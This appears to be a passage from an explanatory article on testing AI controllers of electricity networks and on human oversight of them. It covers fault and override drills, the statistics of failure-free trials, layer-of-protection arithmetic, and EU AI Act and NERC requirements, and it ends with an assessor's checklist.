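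Testers should simulate sensor faults by making readings freeze, jump, swap places and drift. Drift is the hardest to detect because each reading looks much like the one before. Suppose a meter's reading falls 1 megawatt further below the true flow each day, and an alarm sounds when it differs from a second, accurate meter by 20 megawatts. The alarm would take 20 days to sound. If the operating limit allows for a meter error of only 10 megawatts, the network could spend the last ten days with too little margin. The test would show that either the alarm or the margin has to change.

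Testers should cut the controller's communication link halfway through a series of commands, then restore it and check that no old command takes effect. They should also block each direction separately, because a controller that can still send commands but receives no readings is more dangerous than one that has lost all contact. A test passes only if every device's behaviour matches the control room's list.

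**Unseen network layouts.** A network with 200 lines has 19,900 possible pairs of lines out of service and more than 1.3 million possible groups of three. At two seconds per simulation, all the pairs would take about 11 hours, but the groups of three would take a month. Testers could run every pair and only those groups of three most likely to be out of service together, such as lines that cross the same forest. Some of these layouts should be absent from the training data. Otherwise, the controller may pass by using a memorised response that it cannot adapt.

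The worst simultaneous faults in practice tend to share a cause, so random combinations waste most of the testing time. A storm can bring down both a line and the radio mast that carries its readings. At Callide, one failure of the direct-current supply disabled both control and protection equipment. Testers should list shared causes, such as a power supply, a cable trench or a software update, and test what happens when everything that depends on each one fails at once.

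### Unannounced override drills

In a simulator session, operators know that something is about to go wrong, so they react faster than they would on an ordinary shift. The company also needs some drills that start without warning at the real desk.

Live drills must not endanger the network. On a calm day, a trainer could have the controller begin an odd but harmless change within the battery's permitted 10 megawatts, while a second qualified person watches and can end the drill. More dangerous scenarios, such as a gas leak during a line overload, should be run in the simulator.

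The main measure is the time to a stable manual state, from the first sign of trouble until flows and voltages have stayed within their limits for, say, five minutes under manual control. Testers should also record when the operator noticed the trouble and when the switch confirmed the takeover, because the remedy for a slow drill depends on which stage caused the delay. In the earlier battery example, the operator had to take over within three minutes. Suppose five operators take 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2 and 4 minutes. One of them is too late, even though the average of 2.2 minutes is within the limit.

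Tests of how operators review proposals should measure both the share of errors they catch and the share of sound proposals they refuse, because an operator who refuses everything catches every error. For example, if operators see 200 proposals in a simulator, 40 of them with planted errors, and refuse 36 of the bad ones and 24 of the 160 sound ones, they catch 90 per cent of the errors but refuse 15 per cent of the sound proposals.

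On the live network, perhaps only one proposal in 100 is bad. Out of 1,000 proposals, operators with the same habits would refuse nine bad ones and about 149 good ones. Refusing that many good proposals might be acceptable for battery savings, but it could be dangerous if many of them were urgent voltage corrections. Testers should measure the safety filter in the same way, since a filter that blocks everything never lets the controller break a limit but makes it useless.

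### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a controller has a probability p of failing in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A controller that completes 300 trials without a failure may still have a failure rate of about 1 per cent. If it failed on average once in 100 trials, it would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 300. The 1 per cent figure is an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, and the true rate may be much lower.

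The same formula applies to people. Thirty successful drills in a row support a claim that the override fails no more than about one time in ten. If one drill fails, the company needs 46 drills in total to support the same claim. Even after fixing the cause, it may discard the failed drill only if it starts the count again.

The condition that companies most easily overlook is that trials must be independent. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 300 decisions in 25 hours, but if the weather and the network barely change, those decisions are closer to one trial than to 300. If the 300 trials came from ten storms, and the controller's behaviour hardly varied within each storm, there would be only about ten independent trials, and the failure rate in storms could be as high as 26 per cent.

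A bound from simulator trials also applies only to situations like those in the simulator and, strictly, only to the version of the system tested.

No company can show by direct testing that a controller's accident rate is very low. Showing that it causes no more than one accident in 100,000 years would take about 300,000 site-years without an accident, or three centuries at 1,000 identical sites. Engineers therefore estimate how often each layer of protection fails and multiply the results.

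### Multiplying the layers

This method is called layer of protection analysis. The estimate starts with how often a dangerous event occurs, which is multiplied by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Suppose a controller at a fuel plant sends one dangerous command a year. A person fails to override it one time in ten, and an independent trip fails one time in 100:

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

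This is one accident in 1,000 years, which is 100 times the example target rate of one in 100,000 years. The arrangement is therefore too dangerous, even though both safeguards usually work.

| Arrangement | Calculation | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Override and trip are independent | 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Override relies on the controller's own sensor | 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 100 years |
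| A second, fully independent trip | 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 100,000 years |
| Second trip shares 5% of the first one's failures | 1 × 0.1 × 0.0006 | About 17,000 years |
| Three dangerous commands a year, one trip | 3 × 0.1 × 0.01 | About 330 years |

The override receives no credit in the second row because a faulty sensor that caused the dangerous command would also show the operator that all was well. An operator also receives no credit when there is too little time to respond, as in the leaking hydrogen room after the fan stopped.

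The fourth row shows how much a small shared weakness can raise the chance that both trips fail. Two trips that fail independently would both fail one time in 10,000. If 5 per cent of the first trip's failures also disable the second, perhaps because the same technician set both wrongly, both fail about six times in 10,000. The second trip still helps, but the arrangement no longer meets the target.

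The last row shows why the starting figure needs evidence too. By the same statistics as before, a year without a dangerous command is consistent with a true rate of up to three a year. An assessor should use the higher figure until the record is longer.

Designers can also count a safeguard twice by mistake. If the one command a year counts only commands that get past the safety filter, that figure already includes the filter's effect and cannot be reduced for it again. The target also usually applies to a single site. A company with 50 sites, each expected to have one accident in 1,000 years, should expect an accident at one of them every 20 years.

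### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity or gas as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. After a postponement in 2026, these duties are due to apply from December 2027. Systems on the market before then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

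It may be unclear whether a controller counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A learned safety filter seems to fit that description better than a controller that schedules batteries to save money.

Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it, but sets no maximum takeover time and no minimum number of drills or share of errors caught. An assessor could reasonably argue that a stop button that takes longer to work than the time budget allows doesn't provide effective oversight. Until regulators or courts settle the point, the company has to choose its own figures and defend them.

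In North America, the NERC operating standards described earlier apply whatever software a company uses. If an AI controller pushes the network past an IROL and the network does not return within the limit in time, the system operator is responsible, just as it would be after a person's mistake. But the standards don't require a company to introduce AI in stages, measure automation bias or practise stopping the controller.

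NERC's security standard CIP-010 comes closer, because it requires companies to record the software on important systems and control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing that record. Ampyx Cyber has consulting services to sell, but a company could check for the problem itself by giving the software the same 500 recorded situations every night and comparing the answers with the previous night's. If an answer changes unexpectedly, the software should lose its authority until someone has explained why.

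On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies on it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. So far this is closer to an inquiry than to the audit described in the headline. The commission plans to compare the policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Its concerns include false outputs, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

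The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Taken literally, this definition covers ordinary economic dispatch as well as machine learning. Listing systems this broadly is useful because conventional software can also send a dangerous command. But neither a list nor a written policy shows whether an operator could stop the software in time.

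The industry has no common test yet for whether such an arrangement is good enough. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, a project that will produce a risk framework, templates for evidence and an open-source assessment toolkit. The framework will cover levels of autonomy and ways AI can fail. The project's more than 25 founding members include NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products. The suppliers' technical knowledge will be useful, but they should not set the pass marks for their own products.

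### Questions for an assessor

Any one of the answers on the right should stop a release, however good the others are.

| Question | Answer that should stop the release |
|---|---|
| What do the controller, the override and the trip share? | Nobody has traced the sensors, links and power supplies, or the safety calculation gives credit to a safeguard that shares the controller's sensor |
| What would each device do if someone stopped the controller now? | Staff disagree, or they would have to ask the supplier |
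| How long did the slowest unannounced drill take? | Longer than the time budget, or every drill came with a warning |
| How many planted errors did operators approve, and how many sound proposals did they refuse? | The company knows only the overall approval rate |
| How many independent trials has this version passed? | The figure counts five-minute steps, or comes from an earlier version |
| When did the fallback last run the equipment for an hour? | Never, or only in a simulator |
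| Who can send the software back a stage? | Only a manager who is not on shift, or the supplier |

The assessor should ask for records as well as answers. For example, the assessor could pick a drill at random and compare the times in the control room's log for that hour with those in the company's summary. If the log is missing, the drill should not count.
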